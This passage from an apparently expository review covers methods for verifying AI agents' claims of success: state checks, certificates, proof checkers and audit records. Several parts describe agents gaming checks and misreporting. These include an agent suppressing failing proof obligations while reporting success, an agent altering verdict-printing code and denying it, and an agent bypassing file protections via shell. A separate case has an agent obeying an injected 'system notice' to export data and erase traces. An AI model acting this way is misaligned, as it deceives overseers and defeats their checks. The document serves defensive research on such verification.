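If the reply passes, the system uses it to update S. Otherwise, it discards the reply and leaves S unchanged.

This check keeps malformed replies out of the model's later reasoning, but it doesn't read the refunds table. If the refund service wrongly replied REFUNDED, the reply would pass. The reverse error could be worse. If the service paid the customer and then returned a garbled reply, ToolGate would discard the reply. S would still contain no refund for R1, so a precondition meant to prevent double refunds would let the agent try again.

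With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 85.5% to 93.0% of tasks in three parts of ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, compared with 82.8% to 90.5% for the strongest alternative. The gain is consistent, but it comes from the whole framework, which also includes a method for finding suitable tools. The completion rate also doesn't measure how often false claims are accepted.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that operate desktop computers, checks the saved result instead. When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate "finish gate" receives the exact task instruction and access to the machine. The gate can run commands and read files but cannot edit them. It does not receive the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, so a confident closing message cannot affect its decision. It must locate the file or application data that the task names, and it may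 not accept evidence found only in another file that the agent created. If the gate rejects the work, the agent tries to fix the problem, for up to three rounds. In one case, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The copy in the Downloads folder was complete, but the calendar's own storage held only 8 events, so the gate rejected the work.

TaskVM's verifier reads fresh screenshots. Its designers bar the system from using anything a person couldn't see on the screen, such as a database key. They argue that internal identifiers can change without any visible difference and give an agent privileges that human users lack. In the StateAct paper, Yang and colleagues raise the strong objection that many different states produce the same screenshot. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number, and some rows may be hidden, so no model can recover the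 stored data from the picture alone. For refunds, a database query is clearly better if the airline can make one. Screenshots are useful for applications whose data the checker can't reach, and for tasks where appearance is what matters.

Praxa makes the separate read path a requirement. Every action the system dispatches ends as verified, failed or uncertain, and the evidence must come from a read that does more than repeat the agent's proposal or the service's reply. An action that times out after dispatch stays uncertain until a later read settles it. Praxa is probably the closest of these designs to the seven steps above, but its central idea is untested. Creadore reports that the code passed all 1,027 of its unit tests, which is evidence that the software follows its own rules. He has also designed an experiment with 420 groups of scenarios, including some in which services falsely acknowledge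 a request. It would test, among other things, whether the full system makes fewer false claims of success than a version without its verification. As of late July 2026, he had not run any of the trials.

### How often these gates are right

StateAct provides the most useful error rates. Yang and colleagues ran it with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, and compared the gate's final verdicts with those of the benchmark's grader. The agent reached the gate on 105 tasks.

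| Final verdict | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

The gate was almost useless as a filter on final claims. It wrongly refused 1 of 29 successes (3%) and wrongly admitted 68 of 76 failures (89%). Of the claims it admitted, 71% were false, compared with 72% if it had admitted everything.

These figures understate how much the gate helped. The grader counts a task as failed unless the result is perfect, and many of the failures were partly right. The final verdicts also leave out claims that the agent repaired after the gate first refused them. The gate sent 28 tasks back at least once, and 6 of them ended in success. In a run without the gate, 25 tasks succeeded (23.1%), compared with 29 (26.9%) with it. The four-task difference could be partly chance, but it is about what one would expect from six successful repairs.

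The gate seems to accept wrong results mainly because nobody gives it expected values. It has to work out the right result from the instruction and the same sources that the agent used, so it often makes the same mistake. By the researchers' count, only 14 of the false acceptances involved errors that a structural check could have caught, such as a file in the wrong place. The gate does catch some wrong values. In one task, it worked out the status of 40 sales leads again and found that the agent had taken one from an outdated record. Yang and colleagues accept that hand-written checkers do better on values, but StateAct's gate covered all 108 tasks without anyone having to write a checker.

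Checking against a post-condition seems to work well only when somebody can state the right result without doing the task. For "refund R1", the expected amount is already in a database field. For "work out which of these sales leads are still active", a checker would have to repeat most of the work to find the expected values.

TaskVM fixes its target and protected values before the agent acts. In a test of 36 tasks scored by a hidden evaluation program, it satisfied every applicable condition in 21, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol. The direct agent often stopped before its changes to a web page had been saved, a failure that a fresh read should catch. Still, three tasks out of 36 is a small difference, and some conditions tested functions that the two simpler agents lacked, such as restoring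 an earlier state. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. The scores measure the whole system, so they can't be compared with the error rates of StateAct's gate.

More checking doesn't always help. Creadore also tested an earlier "reliability layer" in which the agent planned within a budget, verified its own work and rolled back failed changes. In three attempts at each of 12 Terminal-Bench tasks, the agent passed 17 of 36 trials both with and without the layer. With the layer, it used 37% more input text and 51% more output text. This was a small pilot with an old model, GPT-4.1-mini, and it didn't test Praxa's separate read-back. Creadore suggests that the verification may have used up the budget without adding independent information.

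### Holding a claim until the evidence appears

The clearest benefit from an undecided verdict comes from robotics. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAMMA*, work with a simulated robot arm on tasks that require memory, such as pressing several buttons in order. One model watches the camera frames and writes a log of events, including claims such as "completed: press the first button". A second model reads the log and chooses the next step, so a false line can make the robot skip a button. A program therefore tests each claim against evidence from the camera frames, chiefly the output of an object detector, and gives one of four verdicts:

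- Admit: the evidence supports the claim, for example because the button disappears under the gripper, and the claim takes effect.
- Defer: the evidence isn't there yet, for example because the button is still visible in every frame. The claim has no effect, the robot keeps its current goal, and the program tests the claim again at the next step.
- Correct: the claim cites a wrong location, which the program replaces with one that fits the evidence.
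- Reject: the claim is a duplicate, or it is of a kind that a separate program decides.

Across 16 tasks, the robot succeeded in 66.0% of attempts with these checks and 51.2% without them. When the researchers turned off the defer verdict, success on one button task fell from 84% to 57%, and on another from 36% to 13%. They found that the model tended to report a press at the point where presses usually happen, whether or not one was visible.

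About 9 of the 14.8 percentage points of overall gain came from two tasks on which a program did the model's work as well as checking it. In these tasks, the robot had to retrace a route, and the model judged the direction of each stroke no better than chance. A program computed the direction from the detector's output instead, and the model's claims about it were rejected. The gain was larger with a much smaller model, at 25 points, or 18 on the 13 tasks where the programs that extract the evidence were the same for both models. This fits the idea that less reliable agents have more to gain from a check. All of these results come from simulation.

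A refund needs a different version of the defer verdict. If the robot hasn't yet pressed the button, it keeps trying, and usually should. An airline agent that kept trying to issue a refund could pay the customer twice, so it should wait while the checker rereads the database, up to a deadline set in advance.

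## The view that the claimant must supply a certificate

StateAct's gate let most wrong results through because it had to work out the right answer itself, usually from the same sources as the agent. Requiring certificates shifts that work to the claimant. The agent must submit a certificate with each claim, and the gate rejects any claim without one.

As long as no false claim has a certificate that passes, the checker will refuse every false claim, even from an agent that is careless or that training has rewarded for passing the check. Nobody needs to judge the agent's reliability, though an unreliable agent will have more of its claims refused. People have to trust only the checker, so it must be simple enough for them to get right.

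### Algorithms that certify their answers

Computer scientists developed this idea for ordinary programs long before anyone tried it on AI agents. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer describe algorithms that return a certificate with every answer. A simple example is testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that its points can be split into two groups with no line joining two points in the same group.

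Suppose an airline asks an agent to split its cabin crew into two teams, so that nobody shares a team with someone they have quarrelled with. The crew members are the points and the quarrels are the lines. Either answer has a certificate:

- If the agent claims that a split exists, the certificate is a two-colouring, here a list of who goes in which team. The checker goes through the quarrels once and confirms that each one is between the teams.
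- If the agent claims that no split exists, the certificate is an odd cycle, for example Ana–Ben, Ben–Chloe, Chloe–Dev, Dev–Eva and Eva–Ana. If Ana is in team 1, Ben must be in team 2, Chloe in 1, Dev in 2 and Eva in 1, but Eva and Ana have quarrelled. The checker only has to confirm that these five quarrels are on the airline's list and form a loop of odd length, even if the airline employs thousands of people.

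The checker's soundness requires no harder argument than the one-sentence proof that an odd cycle rules out a split. The converse, that every graph without a split contains an odd cycle, is less obvious. It matters only for completeness, because it guarantees that an honest agent can always find a certificate.

If the program that produced the answer is wrong about the next graph, its certificate for that graph will fail.

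### Checking an answer without a certificate

Sometimes the answer alone is enough. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), defined a checker for a program P that is supposed to compute a function f. The checker receives an input x and a confidence level k, and it may run P on other inputs of its choice. It has to meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker answers "correct" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
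- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker answers "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

If P is right about x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may return either verdict. The definition also allows small error rates so that checks can be much faster than the computation.

A test of matrix products that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s shows how this works. Take

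```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    claimed product C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |                        | 43  51 |
```

The correct entry in the bottom right corner is 50. The checker doesn't multiply A by B. It picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with Cr. If C is right, the two always agree. For 2 × 2 matrices there are only four possible vectors:

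| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so one round misses it with probability 1/2, and ten independent rounds miss it with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. These probabilities are upper bounds for wrong products of any size. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Whatever the other entries of r are, changing entry j of r from 0 to 1 changes entry i of (AB − C)r, so at most one of the two choices can miss the error.

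For large matrices, the test takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications of numbers, while ten rounds of the test take 30 million. But the claimant must not know the random vectors in advance. If the claimant knew that the checker would always use (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass.

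### Code that carries its own proof

For program code, George Necula proposed a certificate in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). His problem was a computer that has to run a program from a source it doesn't trust, such as a filter for network packets that runs inside the operating system. It works like this:

1. The consumer, who will run the code, publishes a safety policy, for example which memory the program may read and write.
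2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer's own software goes through the program and computes a logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth implies that the program is safe. If the program reads the memory at some address, part of the formula states that the policy permits reading there.
4. A proof checker tests whether the producer's proof establishes that formula. If it does, the consumer can run the program at full speed, without safety checks along the way.

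The consumer doesn't need a signature or need to know who wrote the code. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the consumer computes a different formula, and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program is also safe.

The consumer must still trust the policy, the software that computes the formula, the proof checker, the logical rules it applies, and the assumptions about how the processor executes each instruction. An error in any of them could let unsafe code through. The guarantee also covers only what the policy covers, so a packet filter that discards every packet can still satisfy a policy that covers only memory safety.

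Few programmers adopted the method, presumably because writing proofs is so laborious. That objection is weaker now that AI agents can write them.

### Agents that build the checkers

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build verified checkers for solvers' answers. A solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. If the constraints describe an attack on a computer system, "satisfiable" means that an attack exists, and the solver can return the values for anyone to test. "Unsatisfiable" means that no attack exists, but there is nothing to inspect. The same is true of "optimal", which means that no better solution exists.

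Verus, which verifies Rust programs against pre- and post-conditions, relies on answers of this kind. It turns the program and its conditions into queries for the solver z3, and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for each one. Other researchers had already found dozens of bugs in z3 that could make such answers wrong. An agent rewarded for passing Verus therefore has a reason to look for such bugs, or for an easier way around the check. In an earlier project, Philipp saw a coding agent add an assumption to suppress failing proof obligations and still report success.

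A certificate gives the checker something to inspect. Take four constraints on two true-or-false variables:

```
1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
```

No values satisfy all four, and a certificate for this has two steps:

```
5.  x               using 1, 2
6.  contradiction   using 5, 3, 4
```

To check step 5, assume that x is false. Constraint 1 then forces y to be true, which breaks constraint 2, so x must be true. In step 6, since x is true, constraint 3 forces y to be true, which breaks constraint 4. Each step lists the constraints to use and their order, so the checker never has to search and stays small enough to verify.

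Philipp calls the setup a verification farm. It builds each checker in stages:

1. A human decides what to build. Agents write a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, together with a proof that any checker following it accepts only true claims. Isabelle's small kernel checks the proof, and Isabelle generates a slow reference checker from the definitions.
2. The human reviews the specification for intent, and separate agents search it for counterexamples. After that the environment refuses changes by the agents that build against it.
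3. Other agents write a fast checker in Rust and verify it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the specification.
4. A separate agent reruns all the tests from a clean state, because an agent's evidence about its own work does not count.
5. A manifest lists everything that a user of the checker still has to trust.

No human reads the code or the proofs. The agents wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. People do need to read the specifications and their copies, which total about 5,100 lines.

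For the basic kind of solver, which handles true-or-false variables, the theorem about the fast checker is

```
accepted  ⟹  ∃ f.  parse(b) = Some f  ∧  ¬ sat(f)
```

In words, if the checker accepts, then the input file b contains a well-formed set of constraints f, and no values satisfy f. The solver doesn't appear in the theorem. Similar theorems cover solvers that also handle arithmetic. Others cover answer-set solvers, which people use for planning and configuration problems and which can claim that a solution is optimal. None of these theorems guarantees that the checker will accept a valid certificate, so a checker that refused every certificate would satisfy them too.

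This was circular, because the fast checkers depend on Verus and Verus depends on z3. Philipp removed the circularity by having the agents extend z3 to write certificates, and then checking every answer z3 gave while Verus verified the checkers. Another program tests the last step of Verus's translation to check that each query has the intended meaning.

| Solver output | Checked | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
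| z3's answers to Verus's queries | 3,726 | 3,726 |
| Runs of the answer-set solver clingo | 15,693 | 15,662 |
| Proofs for true-or-false constraints | 206 | 206 |

The 31 clingo runs that failed produced no valid proof, so their answers remain unconfirmed. Another 322 runs used options that the certificates don't support. Checking z3's answers and the translation took 1,345 seconds, about as long as Verus itself took on the same programs. The fast checker for true-or-false constraints matched the speed of the fastest unverified one.

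The 100% for z3 is based on queries from the three checkers themselves and from 17 small example programs. It shows only that the certificates cover the code they were designed for, and Philipp doesn't claim the same coverage for other people's software.

The bugs found along the way are a better argument for certificates. The answer-set solver clasp returned "unsatisfiable" for a program that has two solutions, and in another case it reported an optimum when a better solution existed. z3 also gave wrong answers, though not for the kinds of query in the farm. A widely used proof checker accepted a "proof" whose only step gave no justification, so someone relying on it would have accepted a false claim as certified.

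### What a checker's user still has to trust

The trusted base of a checker is everything whose failure could make it admit a false claim. Philipp's covers a good deal more than the checking rules:

- the Isabelle kernel, its code generator and the compilers
- the part of Verus that reads the source code, along with its standard library
- the parsers that read the constraints
- the few lines that print the verdict
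- the specifications, and the tools that stop agents from changing them

The verdict-printing code is easy to overlook. In an early version, swapping two exit calls would make the checker print "verified" for every proof it had rejected. Verus still accepted the altered program because its conditions didn't cover the printing. The parsers are also a risk: in one case, two of them read a crafted symbol differently, and the system certified a query it should have refused. A reviewing agent found this after the builders' own tests had passed.

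A checker must also read the original problem directly. A solver called Sundance ignored commands that withdraw constraints, then produced a valid proof about constraints that no longer applied. Philipp's checker for true-or-false constraints accepted the proof because it was correct for the problem Sundance supplied. His checkers for z3's answers avoid this by comparing the certificate with the original input.

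He then attacked the farm with planted defects. The checkers refused all five forged certificates, and the translation test stopped all 39 attacks on it. The tools around them did much worse: they blocked edits to a protected specification through the file editor but not through ordinary shell commands, and they accepted empty tests as passed. One attacking agent changed the printing code so that a rejected proof could appear as verified, then reported that it had created nothing.

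The repaired tools stopped every planted defect, but Philipp had designed the repairs for those same defects. The tools also run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that got past them could rewrite both a protected file and the record that protects it. The evidence for the checkers is strong because anyone can rerun them on the same files, but the only evidence for the process around them is one person's account of one project.

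### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematicians now use the same approach at a much larger scale, mostly with Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The claim that 8,633 is not prime looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem composite : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 8633 :=
  ⟨89, 97, by decide, by decide, by decide⟩
```

The first line states that two numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8,633. The second supplies 89 and 97 and tells Lean to work out the three remaining facts. The last of these, that the product is 8,633, would fail with 96 in place of 97. Research proofs can run to many thousands of lines, but Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks all of them by the same rules. It confirms that the proof establishes exactly the stated theorem, given the proof's assumptions.

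Those assumptions need to be visible. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a commentary on an OpenAI release, describes them. Most modern proofs use three standard axioms, which mathematicians accept. The word `sorry` marks a gap in a proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. An author can also declare new axioms, including, in principle, the theorem itself. The command `native_decide` proves a step by running compiled code, so the user must trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Philipp notes that proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, rely partly on such steps. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms behind any theorem, and a gate should compare that list with the axioms it permits.

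Outsiders can rerun such a check without the producer's help. Lean's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* verifies submitted proofs automatically. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and plby's public repository *Erdos90* contains a Lean proof of the counterexample.

Two OpenAI releases show what a certificate adds. In February, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". In August, OpenAI published ten more results, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model formalized each argument in Lean.

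OpenAI's 6 October release, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, was much larger and only partly formalised. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many proofs and warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors. OpenAI keeps old versions public when it makes corrections.

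The share of the release that has a Lean proof depends on what one counts. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives about 42% of the main results. These are probably much the same proofs, since 42% of the main results is 156 if each family has one. An acceptance gate could admit the formal statements in that group after rerunning the proofs and checking their axioms, but it would have to leave the rest undecided.

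On 7 October, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. A complete Lean proof can't depend on a wrong sign, but the manuscript it accompanies can, because the two may differ. A Cambridge team found such a difference in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

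OpenAI had promised further Lean proofs, but at the end of November Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he was concerned about the larger group without Lean proofs, some of which he thought would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. The independent advisers OpenAI consulted about the release also stressed that their involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Mathematicians therefore still have to read most of the manuscripts before the results can be accepted.

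Even a flawless Lean proof doesn't settle every claim a company might make about a result. The kernel can confirm a theorem, but it can't check whether the idea behind it was new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Claims that have no short certificate

"Nobody has done this before" is hard to certify because it claims that something doesn't exist. One earlier paper would refute it, but no single document can establish it. Claims that something exists are usually much easier to certify, because the claimant can supply the thing itself as the certificate, such as a pair of factors, a team list or a set of values that satisfies some constraints.

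Some claims of non-existence have short certificates because a theorem turns them into claims about something that exists. The odd cycle is one example. Another is the claim that 252 and 105 have no common divisor greater than 21. The certificate is the equation 5 × 105 − 2 × 252 = 21, because any number that divides both 105 and 252 must also divide the left side, and therefore 21. But the certificates in Philipp's tests run to 4.6 gigabytes, and most complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable constraints have no short proof in any system.

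Coding agents often claim that no bugs remain, which is hard to certify. A single failing input certifies that a bug exists, but passing tests show only that the tested inputs work, and a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. To certify that no bugs remain, the agent would need to prove that the program meets a specification, and even that proof would rule out only violations of the specification.

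A logical proof about the agent's program would help show that "nothing else changed" only if that program alone could write to the database. Otherwise the checker needs an exhaustive record, such as complete copies of the database from before and after the run. The airline can keep the certificate itself short by computing a digest, a kind of checksum, for every row, then combining the digests in pairs, level by level, until one digest covers the whole table. A table with a million rows takes about 20 levels.

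An agent that has filled one empty row with a refund can then give the checker the new row and the 20 neighbouring digests on the path to the top. The checker computes the top digest twice, first with the empty row and then with the refund. If the results match the airline's top digests from before and after the run, no other row has changed, unless someone has found two different sets of data with the same digest, which is infeasible with a good method. The agent can supply the 20 digests, but the airline's two top digests must come from a party that the checker trusts to have read the whole table.

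## The view that records settle a claim if the right party wrote them

Checking the resulting state works only while the effect can still be observed. Nobody can observe an agent sending an email or a manager giving approval after it has happened. A certificate doesn't help either, because no calculation can show whether the manager clicked "approve". The only evidence left is in records. People who hold this view would accept a claim based on records, provided that the party whose conduct is in doubt could not have written them.

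Few agents currently meet that condition. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen frameworks for running agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and three keep only a log they write about their own activity. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of them and gave the remaining framework partial credit.

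### Which records can count

In *EIO-Agents*, every record that a claim cites has two labels. The evidence type is what was recorded, such as a receipt for a tool call, a passage from the agent's answer or a human sign-off. The source type is where the record came from, such as the agent's tool calls, a tool's reply, the user or a retrieved document. A record can witness what the agent did only if both types qualify and are compatible. Seven of the 11 evidence types and five of the 10 source types qualify. A tool's reply must come with its call because a reply of REFUNDED could follow either a refund request or a status query.

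| Combinations of evidence type and source type | Number |
|---|---|
| Can witness behaviour | 11 |
| Can witness behaviour only together with the tool call | 3 |
| Compatible, but can never witness behaviour | 13 |
| Incompatible | 83 |
| Total | 110 |

One claim that passes is that a credit-underwriting agent, during a test, acted on an instruction it should not have trusted. In the fifth turn, the user forwarded a "system notice" with instructions to process an export to an outside email address and then remove the address from the agent's working notes. The agent replied that it had processed the export and would now remove the address. The claim cites three records. The agent's tool call meets all the conditions. The agent's reply doesn't count because the citation points to the whole turn rather than an exact passage. The user's message is only context.

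The claim would have failed if it had cited only the user's message, which shows that somebody tried to mislead the agent but not that the agent complied. Many claims in the same test failed for similar reasons. A jury of language models decided 184 of the 243 claims, and 49 of its decisions had no valid evidence. Six relied only on the user's message, and 43 relied only on a quotation that appears in none of the sources for that turn. Under these rules, even a unanimous jury verdict never counts as proof.

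The tool call proves only that the agent issued the export request. The best evidence that any data left the company would be a log from the receiving server. The rule also allows the agent's own answers as witnesses to its behaviour, so not every witness in *EIO-Agents* is independent.

The rule is precise, but it has mostly been tested as software. When somebody changed a recommendation from "block" to "pass" in a finished record, the record failed three separate checks. Nobody has measured how often the resulting verdicts about agents are right. The author also works for the company whose test harness produced the main examples. The checks can't establish that the underlying material came from a real run, and signatures that would at least identify who produced a record are planned but not yet implemented.

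### Choosing the records in advance

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 at the earliest. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article doesn't specify which records settle a given claim. For example, if a firm states, "A person approves every external email," nobody can check the claim until the firm has settled which policy it means, which emails the claim covers, which records would settle it, and who writes those records.

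Zhao calls a claim auditable if four things are fixed before anyone gives a verdict. For this firm they are:

- **Policy and version.** Under version 3 of policy P-7, every external email with an attachment needs a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email.
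- **Actions and period.** The claim covers every such email that the agent sent in March 2026.
- **Records and writers.** The agent writes its own log, the authorization server writes the log of grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, writes the log of deliveries.
- **Decision rule.** The claim is contradicted if the records establish that one email broke the policy. It is supported if the records demonstrably cover every email in scope and each one conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

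The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient. Zhao then works through five situations:

| What the auditor has | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because a configuration contains no record of any email |
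| One email for which all three logs agree on recipient and attachment, with approval four seconds before delivery | This email conforms, but the auditor must still match all the others |
| A delivered email with a confirmation in the agent's chat interface, but no grant in a complete server log | The claim is contradicted |
| An email with no grant on record, from an hour whose server log the firm has lost | This email is undecidable |
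| A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable, because somebody else may have used the account |

The confirmation in the chat interface doesn't count because the agent's own software recorded it and because P-7 requires a grant for a specific recipient and file. The lost log differs from the missing grant because an incomplete log can't show that nobody approved the email.

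The claim is therefore much easier to contradict than to support, because one bad email is enough to contradict it, while supporting it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records. Even complete records wouldn't show whether the person who approved the grant understood what she was approving.

Zhao made up these records for teaching and did not test the method, so its error rate is unknown. The server and the gateway are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, but they belong to the same firm. That is probably good enough for the firm's own auditors. A customer or regulator who suspects the firm itself would want a record from outside it, such as one from the recipient's mail server.

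### Why an intact log can be incomplete

Vendors often offer signed or hash-chained logs as proof of what an agent did. In a hash chain, each entry contains a digest of the one before, so anyone else who holds a copy of a later digest can detect a change to an old entry. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since. Neither shows that the record was true or complete when it was written.

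Zhao proves the point about completeness by comparing two possible worlds. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends email c, which has no grant, and leaves it out of the log. The log and its signatures are the same in both worlds, so an auditor who reads only this log must give the same verdict in both, however strong the signatures are. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

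The proof assumes that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues tested both omission and invention. They gave the coding tool aider a hash chain over its own record. In 14 runs they made it leave out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified all 28 records, and would verify any record the tool produced this way, because the tool computed the chain over whatever it wrote.

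The more surprising result is that records can be incomplete even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Such gaps seem to be uncommon elsewhere. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

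Having a model read the records carefully doesn't solve the problem. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 that omitted a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 did worse than chance, rejecting 8 of the 14 with an omission and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Models also misjudged their own evidence. Three models labelled the passages they cited, and they overstated the share that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. That is a good reason to let a program assign the labels, as *EIO-Agents* does.

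### Adding a second writer

A harness can write anything in its record, but it still has to call the model and act on the environment. Dai and colleagues therefore ran each harness in a sandbox that logged these calls and actions in its own ledger. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating anything missing from the record as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication.

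The researchers fixed the rules for this comparison before collecting one set of runs. In that set, the program caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 clean ones, though with so few clean records the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. In another set, which covered five record formats, it caught 109 of 115 alterations.

This is the best evidence for the view, but it also shows how much depends on what the second writer can observe. A ledger of traffic between the harness and the model would show that the agent asked to send an email, but only something like the mail gateway could show that the email went out. The comparison also assumes that the ledger is right whenever the two accounts disagree. There was some support for this in the first set of runs, where the model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the ledger exactly.

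### Tracing each claim to its source

Even good records are of little use if a checker can't tell which one a claim depends on. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard format in which agents attach a source to every important claim. It has four types of claim, named after the ways of knowing in classical Indian philosophy. The examples here apply them to the email case:

| Type | Example | Check |
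|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "The grant names this recipient" | Fetch the record and compare the field |
| Citation | "P-7 requires a grant" | Fetch the policy and look for the quoted text |
| Inference | "This email complies with P-7" | Apply the named rule to the premises again |
| Analogy | "This email resembles one approved last week" | Recompute the similarity |

The result is "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Measurement and citation claims should get the same result every time. For inferences and analogies, this holds only if the check uses a fixed procedure, because a language model may answer differently on another day. If the agent records no similarity score for an analogy, the claim passes as long as the computation returns any score. Kadaboina advises regulated users to require a recorded score.

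The format includes a digest of the source and a signature so that an auditor can repeat the check later. But if the agent controls the address where the source is stored, it can put a fabricated approval there, and the claim will pass. Kadaboina acknowledges this and leaves the authenticity of sources to other systems. The tests cover only the protocol. A model checker explored 38,563 states without finding a violation, such as an unverified claim reaching a user, and the code passed its 84 tests. A pilot on 100 programming problems measured the alternative approach, in which language models review code, so it provides no error rate for the format.

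*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* uses a similar idea and has much better test results. Its verifier gives each claim an evidence type and a locator, which might be a path in the database, a spreadsheet cell or an event in the transcript. A claim that the agent consulted an account before reporting a total needs locators for two events, so a program can check their order. The program also compares exact values. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model receives only the claim and the cited passage.

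The researchers tested the system on 2,586 requirements from 100 personal-assistant tasks, which people had already graded. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it reached an F1 score of 0.96 at finding unmet requirements, compared with 0.92 for the strongest alternative. In a separate test of 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, it detected 97% of the planted faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs.

On a smaller set of requirements, F1 fell by 0.15 when the verifier had the final state but not the transcript, and by 0.03 when it stopped checking claims against their sources. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the records, which supports the idea that the final state often isn't enough. But these tests don't show what happens when the harness leaves something out of the records, and the paper limits its method to evidence that is reliably recorded.

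The system also marks a requirement as unmet if it runs out of time or can't find evidence. That is reasonable for grading an agent, but the undecided verdicts in Zhao's and Kadaboina's proposals are safer for live work.

### What a record of an approval should contain

The right party can still write a useless record. "Approved" could mean approved for one recipient or anyone, and for today or forever. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) gives the example of an advertising image that a reviewer releases for a website in three countries for six months. If the record contains only the word "released", somebody may later use the image in paid social media, which its licence doesn't cover.

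Brandes derives ten questions that a record of a decision should answer. Several are familiar, such as who decided, on what material and under which rule. Others are easier to forget, such as what the decision does not establish, what must stay true for it to remain valid, whether anyone can reproduce it, and where to challenge it. The record must also be true, but the decision it describes needn't be correct, since a later reader can use a good record of a bad decision to find the mistake.

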